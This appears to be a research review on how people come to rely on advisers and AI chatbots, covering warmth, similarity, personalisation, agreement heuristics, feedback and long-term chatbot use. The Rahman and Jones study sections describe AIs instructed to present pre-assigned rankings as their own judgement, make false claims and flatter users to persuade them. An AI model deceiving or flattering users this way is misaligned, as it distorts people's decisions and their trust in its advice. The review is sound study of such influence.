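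The results may be mixed because friendliness increases reliance only when it also makes an adviser seem more competent. Haran and Weisel's trusting advisers generally seemed more capable, and people followed them more. In *Personalized to Persuade*, warmth did not raise trust in the assistant's competence, which was the only kind of trust that predicted people's decisions. Among people who trusted its competence equally, those who felt more emotional trust were, if anything, less persuaded. But people rated their trust after deciding, so they may partly have been justifying their decisions.

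Friendliness can make an AI seem more intelligent. In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), people rated an agreeable chatbot as more intelligent than a disagreeable one and preferred it as a teammate. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no such effect on perceived intelligence, perhaps because their least human-like chatbot was neutral and factual rather than disagreeable. As with Haran and Weisel's distrusting advisers, the difference between the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots may come as much from people disliking unfriendliness as from their liking friendliness.

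Warmth can also arouse suspicion. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) tested this with 224 people, varying whether a language model paid compliments and whether it changed its opinions to match the user's. Compliments increased trust by making the model feel more like a social presence. But when a complimentary model also adopted the user's opinions, people found it less authentic and trusted it less. A neutral model that adopted the user's opinions seemed authentic and gained trust. These findings are about trust, so they do not show whether people would have rejected the complimentary model's advice.

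The chatbot experiments may underestimate the effect of warmth because their neutral versions already seemed friendly. On seven-point warmth scales, people gave the neutral chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* an average of 4.78, and the neutral assistants in *Personalized to Persuade* 4.49. The experiments therefore compared a fairly warm adviser with a warmer one. They did not test a cold one, so how much less people would rely on it is unknown from these results.

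The questions were also mostly about impersonal matters, such as animals and flood barriers. Haran and Weisel cite a 2005 study in which an adviser's benevolence increased advice-taking on emotionally difficult decisions, while people valued expertise on easier ones. If the same is true of AI, warmth may matter most when someone asks a chatbot about a divorce or a frightening diagnosis. The dating questions in *More Isn't Always Better* were the closest to such a decision and produced the largest difference between the plain and human-like panels, 45% against 52%. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 200 people in each group, but the experiment had about 30.

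## Do similarity and the feeling of being known make advice more persuasive?

A patient could be more willing to follow advice from a doctor who is her own age and sex, shares her reluctance to take drugs, or has read her medical notes. Of these, only reading the notes is likely to make a diagnosis more accurate. Sharing her attitude may help a doctor choose a treatment she can live with, but it does not make the treatment work. An AI system has no age or sex, but it can imitate a user's manner, adopt the user's opinions and store facts about the user's life. These cues can distort reliance if people respond to ones that are irrelevant to the question.

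### When similarity is good evidence

Similarity is most useful on matters of taste. *Receiving advice on matters of taste* (2011), by Yaniv and colleagues, reports four studies in which people chose music using recommendations. They were strongly drawn to advisers who had made similar choices in the past, and demographic similarity also mattered. People with more discriminating taste preferred one similar adviser's opinion to the majority's, but this preference was weaker among less discriminating people.

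People are right to care about an adviser's similarity to them in matters of taste, because the correct answer to "Will I enjoy this?" depends on who is asking. Suppose a judge's and an adviser's enjoyment of restaurants each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at c. If the adviser reports how much they enjoyed a restaurant, that report predicts the judge's enjoyment with an error variance of 2(1 − c). If the judge's own guess has an error variance of 0.5, with errors independent of the adviser's, the judge should give a weight of 0.56 to an adviser whose tastes correlate with theirs at 0.8, but only 0.24 to one whose tastes correlate at 0.2. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* applies a related model to groups. How much people gain from consulting a crowd about their own tastes depends partly on how similar the crowd's preferences are to theirs.

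None of this carries over to questions of fact, where a similar background may even give the judge and adviser the same mistaken beliefs. *The impact of information from similar or different advisors on judgment* (Gino, Shang and Croson, 2009) reports that people do take the question into account to some extent. In three studies, people gave more weight to similar advisers when judging their own actions, but to different advisers when judging other people's. The researchers suggest that this depends on how difficult the judgement is and how informative the advice seems.

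These results are hard to check. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who collected the data for their joint papers, Croson wrote in October 2023 that an outside organisation had run the first experiment, that Gino had run the second and third, and that the co-authors did not have access to the data. The entry contains no allegation of fault in this paper, but the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

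### Shared values and unrelated skills

Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested whether shared values affect reliance on factual advice. They started from a model in which people trust an adviser's competence because of its record, and its motives because it seems to share their values. They asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining and taking ecstasy. For each activity, students saw an estimate from a government agency and another from a consumer organisation. The standard deviation of the errors was 5% of the true risk for the better source and 20% for the worse one. Students saw the true figure after each of the first 16 questions, but not after the last 16.

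Each student saw a photograph and a short text introducing a representative of each source. One representative had answered five statements, such as "money matters more than most things", the same way as the student, and the other had given the opposite answers. One was the same sex and in the same age group as the student, and the other was not.

Students favoured the better source more strongly when its representative shared their values or resembled them physically. The differences, estimated from the test statistics, were about 0.5 standard deviations for shared values and 0.4 for physical resemblance, on a measure that combines the students' estimates with their trust ratings. The effects of values and accuracy did not interact, so shared values seem to have made students favour a source more without changing how much they learned from its record.

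Students gave that record far too little weight. On average, their estimates lay about 60% of the way from the worse source's figure to the better one's. If the sources' errors were independent, the best position was 94% of the way. A judge who always went 60% of the way would have errors with a standard deviation of 8.5%, compared with 5% for copying the better source. Sharing values with the better source moved students' estimates closer to the best position, and sharing values with the worse source moved them further from it, although a person's opinion about money has no bearing on the dangers of mining.

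Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, gave people a stronger reason to ignore an adviser's opinions. Participants learned to classify coloured shapes as "blaps" or not while answering political questions. They saw the answers of four sources, which were computer programs presented as other participants. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions and two on 20%. Within each pair, one was right on about 80% of the shapes and the other on about 50%. Participants saw whether each answer about a shape was correct. They then classified 120 new shapes without feedback, each time choosing which of two sources to hear from.

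| Source | Rated competence with shapes (out of 100) | Share of choices | Answers changed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees politically, 80% accurate | 75 | 33% | 62% |
| Agrees politically, 50% accurate | 69 | 30% | 57% |
| Disagrees politically, 80% accurate | 63 | 24% | 58% |
| Disagrees politically, 50% accurate | 56 | 13% | 42% |

The 97 people in this experiment apparently came to believe that people who shared their politics were better at recognising shapes. They rated the like-minded source that was only guessing as more competent than the accurate source with opposing politics, and chose to hear from the guessing source more often. Perceived competence statistically explained the extra influence of like-minded sources.

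The category of each shape was random, so participants' own answers were right only about half the time. Following a source that was also guessing therefore didn't lower their accuracy on average. But when an accurate source was available, they would have done better to consult it, because always following it would have made them right 80% of the time. Similarity can therefore reduce accuracy by influencing whom people ask, before they receive any advice.

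Political agreement may also have made people less sensitive to accuracy. They changed their answers 16 percentage points more often for the accurate source than for the guessing one when both had opposing politics, but only 5 points more often when both were like-minded, a contrast of borderline statistical significance. People's choice of sources showed a similar pattern, but it disappeared when Marks and colleagues repeated the experiment with 101 people. In the repeat, people again preferred like-minded sources and rated them as more competent, but their preference for the like-minded guesser over the accurate source with opposing politics (27% against 23%) could have been due to chance. Both experiments kept only the people who had correctly identified which sources agreed with them, about 58% of those who started.

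A chatbot that adopts its user's politics might gain the same undeserved credit on medical or financial questions. This is an extrapolation, because participants believed the sources were people. Gaining credit on those questions also differs from being persuasive about politics itself. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes an experiment by Eder and colleagues in which people rated language models that shared their opinions as the most persuasive, although these models changed their opinions the least. People who already agree with a model have little room to move towards it, so testing whether agreement on one subject makes it more persuasive on another would require a question on that other subject.

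### Bank clients and advisers like them

Outside the laboratory, people are also more likely to follow advice from advisers similar to them. In *Birds of a Feather*, Stolper and Walter (2019) examined 2,378 meetings between 1,431 clients and 167 financial advisers at a German savings bank. They compared the securities recommended at each meeting with what the client then bought and sold. The bank assigned clients to advisers more or less at random within each level of service. If clients had chosen their own advisers, they might have picked similar people for reasons that also made them likely to follow advice.

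Clients carried out 74% of recommendations on average. Clients who matched their adviser on sex, age, marital status and parenthood were 8.8 percentage points more likely to follow the advice than clients who matched on none of these, after adjusting for other influences. Men were more likely to follow advice from someone of the same sex and a similar age, while women were more likely to follow advice from someone who shared their marital and parental status.

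Better advice probably does not explain the difference, because the advisers worked from the same sample portfolios, had little discretion over what to recommend and earned no commission. If the portfolios suited the clients, similarity may have helped them by making them more likely to follow the advice. Stolper and Walter warn that the same readiness to trust could leave clients worse off when advisers act against their interests.

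The effect was weaker among long-standing customers of the bank. Their experience may have given them other grounds for deciding, in which case familiarity would reduce the influence of similarity. The researchers also found no effect among clients who worked in finance, and suggest that similarity matters only when clients know much less than their advisers. Only about 39 clients worked in finance, so this is weak evidence.

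### AI advisers that share a user's conclusion or reasons

An AI adviser can agree with a user's conclusion, the values behind it, or both. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people in the US and UK answered a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas and replies to each from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because being there shows care. Another recommended the party because it would strengthen the user's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

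In 40% of cases, participants said they would ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose the adviser that shared both their values and their decision in 31% of cases, and the one that shared only their decision in 29%. The paper suggests that people may want an AI to offer an alternative grounded in values they accept.

The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that participants chose advisers by the decision they recommended and ignored the reasons. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same decision, so people who wanted that decision had to divide their choices between them. If people had wanted the other decision 40% of the time, the split would have been 40%, 30% and 30%. They could have wanted it that often, because the researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire and did not ask participants what they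 would do. In the one comparison that kept the favoured decision constant and changed the reasons, participants showed no detectable preference. A fourth adviser, with the opposite decision and the opposite values, would help separate the explanations.

When participants imagined using the same advisers for new tasks, the preference for the dissenting adviser disappeared. The share who wanted no AI adviser rose from 12% for consulting to 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on their behalf. People with stronger values were more likely to refuse to consult an AI or have it draft a message. The experiment measured which adviser people would choose, not whether they followed its advice, so even a clear preference for shared reasons would not have shown that such reasons are more persuasive.

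### Arguing from facts about the user

Rahman and colleagues tested what happens when an AI uses personal facts in its arguments. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. Each participant saw real market data and a short case for and against each company, discussed the choice with an AI for up to ten minutes, and ranked the companies again. The AI, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, argued for one of the six possible rankings. The researchers had assigned that ranking in advance, regardless of the participant's opinion, but the AI presented it as its own judgement.

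The experiment varied two kinds of personalisation separately. In style-based personalisation, the AI adapted its manner to the participant's answers on a personality questionnaire. With a very extraverted person, for example, it was supposed to be bold and talkative and use exclamation marks and emojis. In context-based personalisation, it received the participant's age group, occupation, income, household, location, values and other details, and had to tie every reply to at least one concrete fact about their life. All versions followed the same six steps of argument and drew on the same evidence. Even the plainest version received the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it.

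The published totals give the share of each group of 60 people who changed their ranking:

| | Plain style | Style matched to personality |
|---|---|---|
| No personal profile used in arguments | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| Arguments tied to personal facts | 55.0% | 63.3% |

Across both styles, context-based personalisation raised the share who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%. It also roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company moved, which for three companies gives 0, 2 or 4. On this scale, people moved an average of 1.48 towards the AI's ranking with context-based personalisation and 0.98 without it. The total change in their rankings averaged 1.72 with it and 1.02 without it, so most, but not all, of the additional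 change was towards the AI's ranking. The personal arguments apparently led some people to reconsider without agreeing with the AI.

Matching the AI's style to the user's had no reliable effect. Reconsideration rose from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. On average, people moved towards the AI almost as much with matched style (1.22) as without it (1.25). But they barely noticed the matching. On a seven-point scale, it raised their sense that the AI communicated in a way suited to them from 4.72 to 5.23, while context-based personalisation raised their sense that the advice drew on their situation from 3.39 to 5.57. More noticeable imitation, or imitation that continued for months, might have a larger effect.

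Although participants noticed that the AI was using personal facts and reported that it had influenced them more, their opinion of it hardly changed.

| Rating | Without context-based personalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trust in its performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Influence on own decision (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

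Only one of the eight ratings, perceived influence, changed detectably. For most of the others, the data rule out an effect larger than 0.4 standard deviations, so trust may still have changed slightly. Even so, a questionnaire about trust would have missed most of personalisation's effect.

These ratings also complicate one explanation of why being known might increase reliance. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, people give an AI's advice more weight when they believe that its knowledge of their circumstances makes it more precise. Here, people moved further towards the AI's ranking without rating it as any more correct. They may have responded to the arguments themselves, because a point about risk is easier to take seriously when it concerns one's own household income. People whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's rated its ranking as less correct but still moved the furthest towards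 it, partly because they had more room to move.

Participants who described themselves as beginner or intermediate investors felt more influenced than advanced investors and experts (5.14 against 4.29). They also changed their rankings more often (52.0% against 38.6%), though that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction. Personal arguments did not have a reliably different effect on the two groups.

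### Influence without a correct answer

The researchers chose companies that people could reasonably rank in any order, so moving towards the AI's ranking was not an error. A participant who changed from B, A, C to A, B, C may have ended up with a better ranking, a worse one or one just as good.

The design still gives some reason for concern. The AI's ranking was fixed before it used any facts about the person, whereas a real adviser might use age and income, which are relevant to investing, to find the ranking that suits a client best. Had the rotation produced the reverse ranking, the AI would have used the same occupation and household to defend it. The extra movement therefore can't have come from the AI finding a better match for the person. By the standard that applies to inconsistent moral advice, at least some participants were influenced by something other than the merits of the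 case.

To show that people made errors, a study would need questions with known answers and an AI that was sometimes wrong. Such a study could test whether people who recognise themselves in an argument stop checking whether it is sound. Rahman and colleagues' participants also had no money at stake, and investors who could lose their savings might be harder to persuade.

### Why larger persuasion studies found so little

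Research on political persuasion gives less support for personalisation. According to Rahman and colleagues' literature review, AI-written political messages tailored to people's demographic and political profiles persuaded no better than untargeted ones. Larger studies of conversations, including work by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that a model's further training, its instructions and the relevant facts it supplied mattered more than personalisation. But in short online debates, an AI with access to people's profiles shifted their agreement more often than human debaters did. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the profile. A review of 57 studies of printed health materials also found that personalised versions had an advantage.

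The findings may differ partly because the facts in a profile are more relevant to some decisions than to others. Income and age bear directly on how much investment risk someone can afford, but may be of little use to an AI arguing about foreign policy. The AI's instructions may also matter. Rahman and colleagues required the AI to use a personal fact in every reply, whereas some earlier studies only gave it access to a profile.

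The choice of outcome measure may explain even more. Political studies commonly measure how strongly people agree with a position, but the stock experiment's main result concerned a ranking of similar options. If someone rates their likelihood of buying one stock at 60 out of 100 and another at 62, raising the first rating by three points reverses their order. A three-point drop in a voter's support for a policy, from 80 to 77, would still leave the voter firmly in favour.

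Rahman and colleagues also asked for such likelihood ratings, and personalisation made no visible difference to them. The gap between the AI's first and last choices widened in the AI's favour by 27.6 points with context-based personalisation and 27.4 without. So on the measure most like a political attitude scale, the conversation moved people considerably and personalisation added almost nothing, as in the large studies. The comparison is imprecise, however, and could have missed a real difference of nearly ten points.

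The doubled odds may also overstate the effect. A study of 240 people can reliably detect only fairly large effects, so estimates that reach significance tend to be too high. The confidence interval extends down to an odds ratio of 1.23, which would be a modest effect. But even a modest effect could change many personal decisions, because people often ask an AI for advice when they can hardly choose between two flats or two job offers.

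## Can people learn from experience how accurate an adviser is?

An adviser's confidence, warmth and similarity to the user distort how much the user relies on it. Familiarity with the adviser could correct these distortions, but only if people learn from experience how often it is right.

People can learn how accurate an adviser is only if they find out the correct answer while they still remember the advice, and can tell whether the advice or something else caused the result. They also need many cases to tell a better adviser from a worse one. Suppose one adviser is right 80% of the time and another 60%. Over ten checked answers, the better adviser has an 88% chance of getting at least seven right, but the worse one still has a 38% chance. Over fifty, the better adviser has a 94% chance of getting at least 36 right, and the worse one has a 5% chance.

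To be useful, an adviser's track record must also be relevant to the next question. An AI's success with recipes is weak evidence that it knows about drug doses, and a new version may be better or worse than the one a user knows.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

People who never learn the correct answer can still judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, especially on questions where they feel sure. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic.

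To see why this works when errors are independent, consider questions with two possible answers. Judge and adviser agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the judge is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, then

agreement = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. In general, the difference in agreement is the difference in accuracy multiplied by 2a − 1, where a is the judge's own accuracy. If the judge is right only half the time, this factor is zero, and agreement provides no information about the adviser's accuracy. Confidence helps because it identifies the questions the judge is more likely to get right. On questions where the judge is 95% likely to be right,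 the same two advisers agree with the judge 77% and 59% of the time.

When advisers share the judge's errors, the less accurate adviser can be the one who agrees with the judge more often. In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung set how often each adviser agreed with the judge separately from how accurate the adviser was. The table shows how two of these advisers would do on 20 questions, of which the judge gets 14 right and 6 wrong.

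| | Agreeable adviser | Accurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the judge is right (14 questions) | 11 | 11 |
| Agrees when the judge is wrong (6 questions) | 5 | 1 |
| Total agreement | 16 (80%) | 12 (60%) |
| Adviser's correct answers | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |

A judge who used agreement to decide which adviser to trust would choose the less accurate one. The agreeable adviser disagrees with the judge four times and is right once, while the accurate adviser disagrees eight times and is right five times. Switching to the adviser's answer at every disagreement would lower the judge's score from 14 to 12 with the agreeable adviser and raise it to 16 with the accurate one.

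In principle, the judge could notice a sign of shared mistakes, because the adviser agrees with them on 16 questions and even a perfect adviser would agree on only 14. But people can spot this only if they know how often they are wrong themselves.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested 46 people, who judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Half of them heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. Without this feedback, people rated advisers who tended to agree with them as more competent, and did not consistently rate accurate advisers above inaccurate ones. Accuracy had some effect on how much the advice influenced their decisions, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, people's ratings depended mainly on accuracy, but they still gave higher ratings to advisers who tended to agree with them and were more influenced by them.

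In a third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with people equally often overall, but differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, people trusted an adviser who tended to agree with their confident answers more than they trusted a neutral one, as the heuristic predicts, but not clearly more than one who tended to agree with their unsure answers. With feedback, they rated the adviser who agreed with their unsure answers as more competent than the one who agreed with their confident ones. This was sensible, because agreement is more informative when people are in doubt.

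Agreement also affects whom people consult. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments, with a final sample of 360 people, in which participants got to know two advisers and then chose between them. When one adviser was more accurate and the other more agreeable, participants who had received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Those without feedback varied widely in which adviser they preferred. In general, they could still tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, but they leaned towards those who agreed with them.

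Jaquiery and Yeung warn that advisers can also gain undeserved trust by tailoring their advice to what people already believe, as an AI that adapts to its user's opinions might.

### Five conversations with an AI

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people learn how reliable an AI is over repeated conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that people in a preliminary test got only 47% right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again.

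The researchers told the AI which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it defended the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how many people then adopted the AI's answer. Participants who received feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Average initial confidence on fifth question | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
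|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When participants received feedback, the AI's record strongly affected whether they followed its advice. In the third experiment, participants answered the fifth question correctly and with great confidence before the AI recommended a wrong answer. If the AI had always been right until then, 67% of participants followed it, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong.

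The 67% does not necessarily show a failure to learn. These people had just seen the AI give four correct answers, including two they had confidently disagreed with. Across the initial questions, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Deferring to the AI was reasonable, and it failed because the researchers had picked a question that the participant had answered correctly. Even people who trust a good adviser only as much as its accuracy warrants will be more easily persuaded by its occasional mistakes.

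The 61% in the first experiment is harder to defend, even allowing for those who would have switched by chance. With only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because people can choose the other answer, but most did not do so after the adviser had made four errors in a row.

Without feedback, the AI's record had no detectable effect on how many participants it persuaded. In the third experiment, the always-wrong AI persuaded 48% of participants and the always-right one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

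This result seems to conflict with Pescetelli and Yeung's finding that people can learn how accurate an adviser is without feedback, but their formula helps to explain it. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had got two right and two wrong, usually with high confidence in all four. The AI agreed with the participant on exactly two, whatever its accuracy, so neither agreement nor confidence could help participants judge the AI. Participants also had only four conversations to learn from, while Pescetelli and Yeung's had hundreds of trials. The result shows what happens when people cannot use their own opinions to judge an adviser. This may be common, because people often ask an AI about things they do not know.

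### Reliance that starts high

Jones and colleagues found only weak signs that people are wary of an unfamiliar AI and rely on it more as it proves accurate. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time. After four conversations in which it had been right, the figure was 90%, but the increase could be due to chance. The rise was larger, from 74% to 90%, in an exploratory comparison that better matched how often the AI was defending the correct answer, but it became uncertain when the researchers used all the first conversations as the baseline.

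Feedback had a clearer effect when it exposed errors. In the first experiment, reliance on the AI that was right half the time fell from 77% to 54% over the first four conversations. In these experiments, people mainly learned from experience to rely on an AI less, and only when they found out that it had been wrong.

The third experiment also tested whether this learning requires conversation. Half the participants saw only a line of text stating the AI's answer. Fewer people followed it (17%, compared with 42% after a conversation), but the AI's record still mattered. With feedback, 25% followed the line when the AI was always right and 6% when it was always wrong. People may therefore learn whether an AI is right much as they learn whether a thermometer works. The study's main measure showed no sign that a good record increased reliance more after a conversation than after a line of text,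 although a secondary measure gave borderline evidence that it did.

### Noticing errors but still following the advice

Participants without feedback resisted some false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it defended the correct answer and 48% when it defended the wrong one. Yet people who had resisted the always-wrong AI followed it on the fifth question as often as others followed the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to reject a claim but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

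People were better at noticing an adviser's errors than at acting on them. In the second experiment, participants rated the always-wrong AI as having made more incorrect statements than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both AIs' advice equally often.

Even with feedback, people could not tell why the AI was wrong. After the first experiment, those who had talked to the always-wrong AI thought it was about equally likely that it had made honest errors and that it had been instructed to mislead them. The difference matters because someone who blames honest errors might still trust the AI on easier questions, which would be unwise if it is trying to deceive them.

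The researchers also analysed 3,563 conversations for tactics that predicted whether a person would adopt the AI's answer, and flattery stood out. When the AI flattered someone in its opening message, the odds that the person would adopt its answer were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for features of the person's own first message. Personal engagement, such as asking about the person's life, did not reliably predict success. Because the researchers did not assign flattery at random, the AI may have flattered people who already seemed open to persuasion. Flattery was also not essential, since GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was still highly persuasive although it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

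### Why a good record helped the AI more than people

In the fourth experiment, some participants received advice from other participants instead of the AI. Overall reliance was 83% for the AI and 65% for human advisers. The gap was wider (83% to 50%) in first conversations where the participant and adviser disagreed, before any adviser had a track record.

A perfect record also increased reliance on the AI much more than on a human. The share of people who followed the AI on the last question rose from 55% to 90%, while the share who followed a human rose only from 45% to 51%, which could be due to chance. People had noticed the humans' successes, since they estimated that human and AI advisers with perfect records had made incorrect statements at similar rates. But a perfect record improved the reliability rating only for the AI.

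The human advisers may have undermined themselves with poor explanations. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements (for example, that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall) in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. These advisers were ordinary participants, not experts or friends, and the researchers had told them to defend an answer they might not understand or believe. The comparison therefore does not show that people would follow an AI over their doctor or sister.

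Several features of the four experiments may have made people unusually easy to persuade. The questions were difficult, participants earned nothing for accuracy, and the AI had instructions to be as persuasive as possible. Participants also spent very little time with the AI. Conversations in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes, and each participant finished in a single session.

In another respect, the experiments made learning easier than it usually is. When an AI is wrong four times in a row, people who see the correct answers can quickly tell that it is unreliable. A typical chatbot is right most of the time, so a user may need to check dozens of answers to discover that it is less reliable than it seems.

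### Recovering from a bad forecast

If errors reduce reliance, an accurate adviser could unfairly lose influence after one conspicuous mistake. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, studied whether reliance recovers after such a mistake. Their final sample of 87 people in the UK forecast river levels for ten rounds to decide how high to stack sandbags. Participants were told that their advice came from either an algorithm or a human expert, but both groups received the same advice. The first round's advice was so bad that participants who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. The advice in the other nine rounds was good, and participants saw the actual water level after each round.

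The bad forecast did not reduce reliance on the algorithm more than reliance on the expert. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight of advice rose by about 0.3 more for the algorithm than for the expert. This estimate is very uncertain and was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial expectations. The experiment had no group that received good advice from the start, so it cannot show whether people were recovering from the error or learning to use good forecasts.

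Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more averse to using a model after seeing it err, but their participants chose only once whose forecasts to use. Leffrang and colleagues' participants kept seeing good forecasts whether they wanted them or not. They also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have helped them recognise the bad forecast as an exception. Someone who abandons a chatbot after a mistake gets neither kind of evidence, so their distrust may persist even if the chatbot is usually right.

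Closeness might protect an adviser from this loss of trust, as it did for the closer friends in Gershoff and Johar's experiment. Users who are fond of a chatbot might be slower to abandon it after one mistake, but also slower to learn from repeated ones. None of the experiments on learning included such a relationship.

### Advice that improves the judge

Experience with an adviser can also make people better at the task itself. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) measured this in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* from the estimates people made before hearing each new piece of advice. In their first experiment, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. Those who had received advice on earlier distances were off by 47% on average in their first estimates of new ones, compared with about 70% for those who had received none. Adjusting those estimates towards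 the new advice reduced the error by only another 5 percentage points, so learning accounted for more than four fifths of the total benefit.

Schultze and colleagues think advice gives people a frame of reference. A student whose distance estimates are consistently longer than the adviser's may start to guess lower. This works best with good advisers. In the third experiment, among students who were given no information about the quality of the advice, the average error of first estimates fell from 56% to 37% with the good adviser and rose from 58% to 67% with the poor one. Across everyone who received poor advice, however, the change could have been due to chance.

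The students could tell the good adviser from the poor one, but they badly underestimated the difference. They put the advisers' average errors at 37% and 49%, when the true figures were 22% and 146%. Very poor estimates can be easy to spot, since most people would doubt a claim that London is 30,000 km from Rome. A chatbot's mistakes may be harder to detect because it can give plausible explanations for them.

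Learning from an adviser also changes how much weight a judge should give its later advice. Suppose the judge and adviser both start with an error spread of 10 and their errors are independent, so the best weight for the advice is 0.5. If the judge's spread falls to 7 and the adviser's stays at 10, the best weight falls to 0.33. The judge's errors will probably also become more like the adviser's, because the judge has adopted some of its habits. The two will then agree more often even though the adviser has not improved, so someone who uses agreement as a sign of accuracy may trust the adviser more when its advice has become less useful to them.

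### How soon and how clearly the truth arrives

Jones and colleagues point out that the prompt, unambiguous feedback in their experiments may be rare in everyday life. The results of financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to appear, and a job application may fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. People therefore have much more opportunity to learn how accurate an adviser is with some kinds of advice than with others.

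| Advice | When the truth arrives | How clearly it reflects on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Often within seconds | Clearly if the program fails, poorly if it has a hidden security flaw |
| Health | Days to decades | Often poorly, because many complaints clear up anyway and serious harm may be rare |
| Money | Immediately for a sum, years for an investment | Clearly for a sum, poorly when markets and luck affect the result |
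| Relationships | Often never | Poorly, because nobody sees what another choice would have led to |

A programmer can easily check fifty answers in a week and learn which kinds of task an AI gets wrong, but a patient may follow bad advice for years without finding out. If the advice doubles a yearly risk of serious harm from 2% to 4%, 96 of every 100 people who follow it will avoid serious harm that year, and they may conclude that the advice was good.

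Many people use one AI for all of these purposes, so they may judge its advice on medicine or marriage by the quality of its code. Participants in a study by Marks and colleagues similarly assumed that people who shared their politics were skilled at classifying shapes. An AI's record on code is better evidence than shared politics, because general ability probably helps with both coding and giving advice, but people cannot tell from it whether the AI has understood a quarrel from one person's account.

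On such questions, people can compare the advice with little except their own opinion. Someone who has half decided to stop speaking to a brother will probably think an adviser who agrees is more perceptive than one who suggests calling him, and may never learn which was right.

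## Does reliance grow over weeks of use with an AI that remembers the user?

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people talked to an AI five times in one sitting. Regular users may talk to the same chatbot for months. Having more conversations, having more information about them stored, and feeling closer to the chatbot could each change how much they rely on it. Experiments lasting days or weeks suggest that people become slightly more willing to act on an AI's advice as they use it, and that memory contributes little to this. Only one of these experiments tested whether people also accept wrong suggestions, and it found no sign that memory makes them do so.

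### Five days of advice about relationships

In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the chatbot. The first started afresh every day. The second received a growing summary of the person's earlier conversations. The third received a profile drawn from a long survey about the person's values, goals, hobbies and recent life events. Everyone had filled in this survey, but only the third version used it.

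After each session, participants used seven-point scales to rate how close they felt to the chatbot, how deep the conversation had been and whether they would act on that day's advice.

| Daily rating | Rise per session without personalisation | Additional rise with memory | Additional rise with survey profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Depth of the conversation | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
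| Would act on the advice | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

All three ratings rose even when the chatbot remembered nothing. From the first session to the last, closeness increased by about 0.6 points and willingness to act on advice by about 0.3. Of the additional rises, only the 0.05 for the survey profile was statistically significant, and barely so.

Participants also rated the chatbot as more competent and useful as the days went by. They could judge whether its replies sounded sensible, but they had only a few days to find out whether its advice worked. Their growing confidence therefore probably came more from comfort than from evidence of accuracy, much like the confidence that the roommates in Swann and Gill's study gained in their judgements of each other.

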